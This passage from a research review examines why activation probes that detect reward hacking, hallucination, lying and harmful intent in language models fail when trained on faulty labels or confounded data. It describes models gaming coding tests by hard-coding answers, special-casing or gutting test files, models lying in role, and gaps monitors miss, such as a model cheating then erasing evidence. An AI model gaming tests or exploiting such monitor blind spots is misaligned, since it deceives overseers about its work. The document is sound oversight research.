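The success-trained probes separated shortcuts from honest work well among transcripts that passed the visible tests, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.93, but not among those that failed, where the AUROCs were 0.47 and 0.16. Removing the failed attempts from the negative examples raised the overall AUROCs only to 0.51 and 0.65. As in the small example, part of the harm comes from the positive group, which still contains only successes.

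In a further control, the researchers trained probes to predict only whether the visible tests passed. These probes scored 0.35 and 0.13 on attempts. The researchers conclude that passing the tests does not by itself explain the reversal, and using the actual test result as the score does give a milder reversal, at 0.43. But a probe that has learned what passing code looks like reverses the ranking at least as strongly as a success-trained probe, so the appearance of working code is probably a large part of what the success-trained probes learned.

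### Read-only tests and a second model

Training on success labels harmed the probes much less in the read-only version. The hardest comparison in that version is between failed attempts and honest failures. On it, the averaged-activation probe scored 0.99 when trained on attempts and 0.84 when trained on successes. The self-report probe and the second-pass probe scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower when trained on successes, and MultiMax scored 0.99 with either label.

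Two differences probably explain this. The success label already covers 79% of read-only attempts. The attempts it misses also use the same techniques as those it catches, hard-coding and special-casing, so a probe that recognises hard-coded answers will find them whether or not the program passes.

The read-only shortcuts are also easy to spot. In the test data, 93% of the cheating programs contain a comment naming the shortcut. A classifier using seven simple features of the program text, such as the share of expected outputs that appear word for word in the program, reached an AUROC of 0.98. High scores on this data therefore provide little evidence about detecting shortcuts that no comment mentions.

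Jiang and colleagues repeated the editable version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose shortcuts were almost all test edits. Detectors trained on attempts scored 0.84 to 0.995 on attempts, while those trained on successes scored 0.45 to 0.70. The loss was again large, but most of the activation probes performed close to chance instead of reversing the ranking.

### Gaps in the attempt labels

The attempt labels also came from a partial detector at first. To limit the number of transcripts to judge, the researchers sent GPT-5.4 only those that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and skipped any with a program shorter than 20 characters. They counted every transcript they didn't send as innocent.

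They then checked a random sample of 1,000 skipped editable transcripts and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without writing a program, so the length rule had excluded them. Among the read-only transcripts that failed the visible tests, about 7% contained failed attempts at hard-coding or special-casing. Judging both groups in full added 8,413 positives. The original screen had caught only 75% of the final total.

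The screen had a recall of 75%, but it labelled a whole family of shortcuts as innocent, and probes trained on these original labels learned the same error. On transcripts with emptied tests, the averaged-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.16 and the self-report probe 0.20, so both tended to rank this kind of cheating below honest failure. MultiMax did better, with an AUROC of 0.80.

The screen could also contaminate a classifier through its features. One version of a text-based baseline had an extra feature that was set only if the judge had examined the transcript. On read-only tests, where the other features carried no information, the baseline scored 0.50 without the extra feature and 0.88 with it.

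The judge itself appears reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with it on 95.9% of 107,035 transcripts from earlier collections. A human annotator, who did not see the judge's labels but had an LLM's help in reading the code, agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of 305 transcripts. Of the nine disagreements, five concerned edits to the test file that the annotator did not count as shortcuts, and only two were clear false alarms by the judge. But agreement between judges cannot reveal shortcuts in transcripts that no judge reads. The researchers found such shortcuts by sampling the unflagged group.

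A further 36,661 editable transcripts still have a negative label that no judge has checked. A sample of 901 contained five shortcuts, which suggests that about 200 remain.

### Shortcuts left out of training

A detector may also miss one kind of shortcut entirely, leaving it out of the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of such omissions by removing one family of shortcuts at a time from MultiMax's positive examples and measuring how well it detected that family. MultiMax still detected hard-coding with an AUROC of 0.992 and special-casing with an AUROC of 0.999, but its AUROC for test tampering fell from 0.968 to 0.764.

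Hard-coding and special-casing are similar, so training on one largely covers the other. Tampering is different because it happens in another file. Each transcript has only one category label, so a removed family may also share some behaviour with the families that remained.

The probe's design also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. When trained only on editable transcripts, MultiMax scored 0.959 on read-only shortcuts, while a probe that learns how much weight to give each token scored 0.671. MultiMax also did better in cross-validation on the original training data. But on a different set of programming tasks, with no further training, MultiMax scored 0.634 and the other probe 0.917. The cheating and honest programs in that set came from differently trained models, so a difference in style may have affected both scores.

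Most of the shortcuts in these experiments came from prompts that permitted them, but the probes also detected shortcuts that the prompt had not permitted. Jiang and colleagues applied the probes to 4,000 read-only transcripts with a neutral prompt, and 37 of these transcripts contained shortcuts. At a fixed threshold, the probes caught 70% to 87% of the 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest transcripts.

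### Hallucination labels from web searches

It is harder to work out what an LLM judge misses than what a rule misses. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data by picking out names, dates and citations in long answers, searching the web, and marking each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information.

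The researchers treated both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations. They instructed Claude to choose "insufficient information" for obscure claims it could not confirm. The labelling errors therefore depend on content, since a genuine but little-known citation is more likely to be mislabelled than a famous one.

Obeso and colleagues measured the accuracy of Claude's labels in two ways. First, a human annotator checked 50 random entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. In the second check, a language model paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors into 100 samples. Claude caught 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it examined. Obeso and colleagues warn that natural hallucinations may be harder to verify than these inserted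 errors.

Claude correctly labelled every altered entity it examined, and the 175 it missed were all ones it had never picked out for checking. Training treats text outside the marked entities as free of hallucinations, but at first gives that text only a tenth of the weight of marked text, then reduces its weight towards zero as training continues. The missed hallucinations therefore do less damage than they would in an ordinary probe. But the long-form tests score only marked entities, so the results do not show how the probes handle the hallucinations Claude overlooked.

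The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The adapted probe also trains small additions to the model's own weights.

| Test | Source of the test labels | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Claude with web search | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | Claude with web search | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | Known correct answers | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | Correctness of the final answer | 0.86 | 0.88 |

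The mathematics result is the best evidence that the probes learned more than Claude's labelling habits, because the mathematics labels do not depend on web searches and the training data contained no mathematics problems.

The scores on long answers are harder to interpret because they depend on how common hallucinations are. Suppose Claude catches every hallucination among the marked entities and wrongly flags a random 15.8% of the rest. A perfect probe would then score 0.93 on Claude's labels if half the marked entities are really hallucinated, but 0.87 if 30% are. At 30%, the linear probe would be about as good as the labels allow, and the adapted probe's 0.90 would mean it had learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes.

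Obeso and colleagues also relabelled 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. The probes scored about 0.01 higher on the new labels than on the originals. If the probes had mostly learned mistakes specific to Sonnet, their scores should have fallen. Mistakes that the two models share, such as failing to find an obscure source, would not show up in this comparison.

Because the method focuses on entities, it can also miss fabrications that contain no invented names, such as an answer that links two real people through an event that never happened. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method isn't designed to catch them all.

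### Labels that record which model wrote the text

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built the monitor mentioned earlier, whose labels record only which variant of a model wrote a text. They took versions of Qwen, Llama and Falcon with seven or eight billion parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then converted the copies' activations into sparse-autoencoder features and trained logistic-regression classifiers to tell which copy the features came from.

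Such a label would wrongly mark every honest answer from the hacking copy as a hack, and it would miss any hack by the ordinary copy. Both copies answered the same test prompts, so the topic of the question is not a confounder, but the style of the answer could be.

The researchers also tested the monitor on models fine-tuned on data containing between 5% and 90% hacking examples. The monitor's average score rose with this share, though less steadily for Qwen. The score would rise whether the monitor detected hacking or the style of the hacking dataset, since more hacking examples also mean more text in that style.

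Comparing the monitor with GPT-4o's labels for individual answers is more informative. The monitor's F1 scores against these labels were between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixed models, and between 0.78 and 0.96 on the models trained only on hacking. These scores depend on the share of answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If it labelled 82% of them as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.90. An AUROC computed within each mixed model would have been a better test, because a style shared by all of a model's answers could not raise it.

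*HACKTRACE* avoids this confounder because its honest and cheating transcripts come from the same model working on the same problems.

### Labelling deception

People can settle most disputes about whether a model reward hacked in code by inspecting the files. Deception also depends on what the model believes and intends, which its output does not directly show. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage of reliable examples and find them valuable but insufficient on their own. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the more basic question of how a description in terms of intentions, such as "the model is deceiving the user", relates to the mechanisms inside the model.

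The research group EleutherAI faced this problem when labelling lies for Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. The organisers asked a model about a topic several times without pressuring it to lie. If its answers were consistent, they treated those answers as its belief and labelled later statements that contradicted them as lies.

This rule doesn't test whether the model is trying to mislead anyone. In an example from EleutherAI, a model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Under the rule, this reply counts as a lie, although no reader would be fooled.

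The rule also misses deception that involves no false statement. An agent reporting on a long task can mislead by leaving something out or slanting its account. Anthropic likewise notes that a lie detector scores only assertions, while a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A probe trained on the rule's labels would therefore learn to treat misleading omissions as honest.

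An LLM judge brings a different bias. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Although the replies were identical, three judges told the two groups apart with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's, because whether a judge could answer a question predicted even better whether the reply was a lie, with an AUROC of about 0.82. If such a judge labelled training data, its errors would be concentrated on questions where its knowledge differs from the judged model's.

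EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes during the contest, most of them difference-of-means directions. They often did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on new data. The group later tested five of its probes on a broad collection of deception datasets, and each had a significantly reversed ranking on at least one. EleutherAI suggests that the probes detect real signals of lying whose role changes with the context. The labels may also contribute to the reversals, since the collection includes factual lies, kept secrets, deliberate underperformance and hallucinations, which are not all deceptive in the same sense.

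Some researchers try to ensure that the labels are correct by training a model to lie. According to *Did you lie*, most existing models of this kind do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. For the paper, researchers trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning provides evidence of this belief. Every activation-based detector they tested did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

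That result fits a warning in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that a probe trained on prompted deception may detect signs of the prompt. EleutherAI reduced this risk for the one linear probe in its final entry by comparing lies with honest answers that the model gave under the same instruction to lie. Because the instruction was present for both sets of answers, its effect largely cancels out.

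None of these groups steered a model with a direction built from a partial detector's labels. Jiang and colleagues used some of their probes as penalties in training but did not subtract a direction from the model's activations. We therefore don't know whether removing a direction for successful hacks would make failed attempts less or more frequent.

The missed cases in *HACKTRACE* were also mostly failed attempts, and many were crude, whereas a lab's judge is more likely to miss hacks that succeed and resemble honest work. Researchers would need a trusted collection of these subtle hacks to test how a probe ranks them. The attempt labels do not provide one because they describe only the final files, so a transcript in which the model cheated and then removed the evidence counts as honest.

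## Stress tests of what trained probes respond to

A probe can score almost perfectly on held-out data while responding mainly to a confounder, because the confounder usually accompanies the label there too. Researchers can detect this by building test data in which the confounder is present when the target behaviour is absent, and vice versa. When one group did this with eight published lie-detection probes, every probe failed at least one test. Some of the probes were trained on correctly labelled examples, so a better detector would not have prevented their failures.

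### Setting the confounder against the target

Suppose a probe's score for an example is

score = *aT* + *bC* + noise,

where *T* is 1 if the target behaviour is present and 0 if it isn't, and *C* does the same for the confounder. In ordinary test data, the misbehaving examples have the confounder and the innocent ones lack it, so the average scores of the two groups differ by *a* + *b*. In the stress test it is the innocent examples that have the confounder, so the difference is *a* − *b*. The table gives the AUROCs for four probes if the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of one.

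| Weight on the target (*a*) | Weight on the confounder (*b*) | AUROC on ordinary data | AUROC on the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The ordinary test cannot distinguish these probes. On the stress test, a score below 0.5 means that the confounder outweighs the target, although the probe may still give the target some weight, as in the third row. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because a probe that weights both equally would get it, as would one that responds to neither.

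### Lie detectors and role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied this design to probes meant to recognise false statements. They wrote 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), each giving the model a persona that rejects some established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in persona and once as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and the opposite way in persona.

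Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant. A model playing a flat-earther counts as lying under this definition when it calls the Earth flat, even though the statement is sincere within the role. They chose the definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same false information either way.

In the original data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers built a second version in which both answers to a question follow the same persona prompt. In this version, the true answer is also less likely than the false one and departs from the role.

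Three further tests isolate possible confounders:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, mostly answered wrongly, it finds the wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one in every test pair.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
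- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer appears as [11], which obeys it.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a true answer a higher honesty score than a false one. All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

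| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The same idea, with a direction found by principal component analysis | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
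| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

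Von Klinski and colleagues adapted the probe in the second row from the one in the first. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already tested the probes in the third and fifth rows on concealed insider trading and similar cases.

Most of the probes look useful on the original prompts, but three of them rank true answers below false ones under a shared persona prompt. Eight of the nine older probes score below 0.4 on the compliance test. The ninth, trained on a single question about deception, scores 0.96 on that test but 0.20 on the original prompts and 0.00 on persona belief, so its high compliance score is probably an accident of its direction pointing the wrong way.

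Likelihood cannot fully explain the compliance result. The compliant wrong answer is probably also the likelier one, but the probes trained on true and false statements score 0.98 and 1.00 when likelihood is the only factor at odds with truth. The quiz may be an easy test, though, because each round states the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could do well by detecting that the reply contradicts the text just above it.

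The probes' failures under the shared persona prompt can't be explained just by the presence of text the model would not have written. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt instead, which makes the false answers the ones the model would not have written. The score of the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.33 to 0.99, and the average over all ten probes rose from 0.68 to 0.80, slightly above its level on the original prompts.

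#### Training on answers that break the instruction

The new probe uses the same kinds of statement as the second row of the table, plus what von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite questions. In one, the system prompt reads "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both replies and label "Yes" honest and "No" deceptive. In these examples the true reply disobeys the instruction, and the model assigns more than 99% probability to the obedient reply.

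Comparing intermediate versions shows the effect of each change. Reading the activation at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised the score under a shared persona prompt from 0.61 to 0.90, but raised the compliance score only from 0.07 to 0.16. Adding the forced-opposite questions to the chat-format statements raised the shared-persona score from 0.89 to 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00.

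Forced-opposite questions make up a third of the training data. If compliance shifts the activations equally in every format, a difference-of-means direction computed from this data would still contain a third of the original compliance component, because compliance would shift two thirds of the examples one way and one third the other. The new probe is a logistic regression, which must also classify the forced-opposite examples correctly and so cannot rely on compliance. A difference of means would need about as many opposed examples as ordinary ones to cancel the compliance component.

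The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are weak evidence that the new probe detects lies in general, since its training data contained the same oppositions as the tests. Its results on the personas are better evidence, because its training data included no personas. It does worst on fictional ones. Under the shared prompt, it scores 0.89 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books on Llama but only 0.69 on Gemma 3 27B. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model's training text describes fictional worlds so fully and consistently that its knowledge of them is entangled with its knowledge of the real world.

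#### Confounders nobody has named

The near-universal reversal on compliance is specific to Llama. On Gemma 3 27B, two of the nine older probes score above 0.5, one of them at 0.99. On Gemma 4 31B, only four of the nine score below 0.5. The same training data can produce different probes on different models, so passing a stress test on one model is weak evidence that a probe trained on the same data will pass on another.

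Gemma 4 also provides the clearest sign that the list of confounders is incomplete. Its "Did you lie?" probe scores 1.00 on the original prompts, likelihood and persona belief, and 0.99 on compliance, but only 0.17 under a shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further undiscovered confounders. One candidate is the follow-up question. A model playing a flat-earther that has just called the Earth round might well answer, in character, that it lied, and this probe reads the activation at that answer. Nora's private belief about a multiplication would not have the same effect, because the prompt allows her to contradict it.

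### Different instructions, different deceptions

Several of the probes above were trained on pairs of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, each followed by the same factual statement. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens they averaged over. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

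Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of particular statements. Part of the result, however, follows from the design. The two classes in the training data contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so the facts largely cancel out. Changing the instruction would therefore change the direction more than changing the facts, whether the probe has learned intention or only the wording of a prompt. Better evidence for intention comes from seven control pairs about harmless behaviours, such as joking or asking for clarification. The probes derived from these pairs produced scores that resembled one another more than they resembled the scores of the deception probes.

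No single pair of instructions works well on every dataset. Across ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses, the default pair, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from those aimed at specific kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, gave 0.797.

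That last figure is too optimistic for practical use, because the researchers chose each winner using the same data they scored it on. When they picked the winner on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for 16 kinds of deception. The probe aimed at a given kind beat the default for 12 of them but ranked in the top three for only eight, so the kinds overlap a good deal.

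The largest gain was on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. The default probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe built from instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lying did not.

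Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe scores truthful responses as deceptive when the role requires a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately created the same conflict between telling the truth and following instructions. The reversed score on MASK may therefore reflect a compliance confounder in data that nobody designed to reveal it.

### Words that sound harmful

A probe that screens users' requests for malicious intent could do well by reacting only to words such as "bomb" and "hack", which harmful requests tend to contain. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested this by removing the words that best predicted the label. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper concludes that such probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

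Keyword counting alone would not produce an AUROC below 0.10. If a probe only counted keywords, removing them from every prompt would give all prompts the same score and an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing this probe's ranking would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the edited prompts still differ in some way that the probe responds to strongly, but in the wrong direction.

At least three things could produce this reversal. First, the editing may be uneven. If malicious prompts contain three trigger words and benign ones contain one, deleting the words only from the malicious prompts leaves them with fewer than the benign ones, and even a probe that only counts keywords would score the benign prompts as more malicious. Second, deletion may leave malicious prompts shorter or more garbled because they contained more trigger words, and the probe may score garbled text as benign. Third, the probe may have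 learned to lower its score for a feature, such as length, that correlates with trigger words in both kinds of prompt. Malicious prompts would still have that feature after the words are deleted, so the probe would still lower their scores.

Deleting the same number of ordinary words from the benign prompts, and training a fresh probe on the edited text to see what information remains, would help to separate these explanations. The collapse establishes that the original probes depended heavily on the deleted words, but not that the activations contain nothing else about intent. *The Illusion of Intent* also includes a test that avoids the problem of editing by using benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in purpose. Standard probes had weaknesses on this test too, and training on such pairs made them substantially more robust in a small pilot.

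In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful requests while keeping their form. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes, trained on the last token's activation, had classified at least 98% of the original prompts correctly, but they flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their form as well, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

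The probes in one study failed without the telling words, while those in the other kept flagging prompts that had lost them. These results are compatible if the telling words include the phrasing of the request, such as "How to make a", as well as words like "bomb". A method that deletes whatever best predicts the label may delete both. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the same data, so the wording alone was almost enough to predict the label.

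They also report that accuracy fell to between 0% and 31% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from another source. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so this figure is a true positive rate at a fixed threshold and doesn't show how well the probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe that separated them well would do just as badly if it gave lower scores to everything in a new style. Testing the probes on harmless requests in the same style would show whether this happened. On a set of benign questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

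*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families and found a more favourable result. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed classifiers that used only the words. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that such probes "only partly" respond to more than the words, which seems right for this whole group of results.

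### Methods that use no labels

Probes can pick up confounders even when no labels are used to find them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One of them, contrast-consistent search, takes each question twice, once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", and looks for a direction along which the two versions receive confident and opposite scores. Truth meets this condition because exactly one of the two answers is correct, but so does any other feature that only one answer has.

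Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added an irrelevant cue to one of the two at random. When the cue was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They attribute the pattern to salience, meaning how prominently the model represents each feature. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately from the loss of accuracy it is supposed to explain.

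A test on real political statements is closer to a detector's problem. Each statement has labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method found political leaning when the prompt was about it, and nearly every method still found it when the prompt was about factual correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components of the activations. On comments from news sites, most methods, including the ensembles, tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

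The tests also included probes trained on correct labels for a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. These probes tracked political leaning too, so correct labels on easy examples were not enough to produce the right direction for harder ones.

Misbehaviour is usually rare, which is a problem for methods that expect a balanced mixture. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether each method ranked malicious sequences below safe ones. None of the label-free methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, and never on the commands, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Part of this problem appeared even with a balanced mixture, and *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account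 of the work, attributes that part to features such as answer length.

Someone who uses these methods because no reliable labels exist also has no reliable labels to test them with. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of these methods can go unnoticed until they do serious damage.

### Building a probe that is wrong on purpose

All of these tests require researchers to guess the confounder in advance. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoided this with the second probe described earlier, whose positive training examples were all false alarms of the first. The second probe for "horse" is trained without any horses, so it can detect them only through features that tend to accompany them. If it is nearly as accurate as the first probe, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned the concept. The two probes' directions also have an average similarity of 0.62, which is high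 compared with the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", related concepts that often share a room.

The misaligned direction can also help identify the confounder. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted from the original direction the component it shared with the misaligned one, then generated images that strongly activated the direction before and after the subtraction. For "car", the images from the original direction showed vegetation and stretches of road, which were much fainter after the subtraction. At a similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes 38% of the direction's squared length. Some of what it removes may belong to the concept, because an image that a probe mistakes for a car may contain car-like features. The researchers suspect that subtracting several such directions could be useful, but they note that this assumes subtraction works better than training with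 more hard negative examples, such as these false alarms.

The procedure would carry over fairly easily to misbehaviour. Researchers would collect innocent transcripts that a hacking probe flags, train a second probe on them, and test how well it finds real hacks. But they would need to be sure that the transcripts are innocent. If they rely on the original detector for that, some of the supposed false alarms will be hacks it missed, and the second probe will do well because it was trained on real hacks.

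### Faulty labels or a lopsided dataset

Humans, not a faulty detector, labelled the images in that study. The harmful requests that Wang and colleagues used were really harmful, and the label-free methods used no labels. In the earlier formula, such confounders are part of μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between real and innocent examples in the dataset. A detector's errors add a separate bias term, and a stress test measures the sum of the two.

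The lie detectors show how hard it is to separate the two. The probes based on instruction pairs score 0.17 and 0.07 on compliance. Their labels are wrong for the purpose, since the "dishonest" examples contain true facts and the label records only the instruction. But the probes trained on true and false statements have correct labels and score 0.07 and 0.11, so the wrong labels may not explain the first probes' scores.

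A label can be accurate but record something other than the target. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe that seemed to detect malicious instructions displayed on a web page, with an AUROC of 0.998. The label recorded only whether the page had an overlaid banner, and a banner of scrambled text could score as high as a malicious one. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its original. However, the direction's score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 342 cases in which the model then continued an unsafe course of action. On another model, their probes identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for what the model would do next reached only 0.801.

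A hand-checked sample can distinguish the two sources where a stress test cannot. Suppose a detector flags a quarter of all transcripts, raises no false alarms, and flags mostly transcripts that contain a certain kind of comment. The table shows two situations that someone with only the labels could not tell apart.

| | Confounder in the dataset | Confounder from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases among all transcripts | 25% | 50% |
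| Real cases that the detector catches | All | Half |
| Flagged transcripts with the comment | 90% | 90% |
| Unflagged transcripts with the comment | 30% | 30% |
| All real cases with the comment | 90% | 45% |
| All innocent transcripts with the comment | 30% | 45% |

In the left-hand column, misbehaviour and the comment really are associated in this dataset. In the right-hand column they are unrelated, but they appear linked because the detector misses most of the real cases without the comment. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would quickly distinguish the two situations, because about a third would contain misbehaviour in the right-hand column and none would in the left-hand column.

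Another test is to keep the examples fixed, correct the labels and retrain the probe. Few studies can do this because it requires a large set of trustworthy labels. Jiang and colleagues switched from success labels to attempt labels on the same kinds of transcript, which raised one probe's AUROC on attempts from 0.30 to 0.96, so most of that reversal came from the labels.

The two problems also need different remedies. For a lopsided dataset, researchers can add real cases without the comment and innocent transcripts with it, much as von Klinski and colleagues added forced-opposite questions. If the detector caused the problem and also labels the additions, it will mark most of the new real cases as innocent, and the probe will learn the detector's mistake more thoroughly.

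## Weak-to-strong generalization: when a student corrects its teacher's errors

A model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than the labeller. This happens when the labeller's mistakes are harder to learn than its correct answers. A linear probe on fixed activations cannot predict random mistakes, so they mostly average out. But if the activations clearly represent the rule that a detector follows, the probe can learn that rule instead of the target behaviour.

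### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
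3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy on correctly labelled test data. A PGR of 1 means that the flawed labels did no harm, and a PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later studies keep the same steps and the same measure.

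One of the experiments used linear probes on fixed activations from DINO, a family of vision networks trained without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of images correctly. On the stronger of two DINO networks, a probe trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2% accuracy, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The PGR is therefore 7.6/18.3, or 42%. On the weaker network it was 58%.

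The main experiments fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
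| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some teachers close to the student in size | Training models of intermediate size in between helped, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training on the text of the replies added 10 to 20 percentage points |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely. Results were worst on the preference task, which is the closest of the three tasks to judging a model's behaviour.

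### Copying the teacher's mistakes

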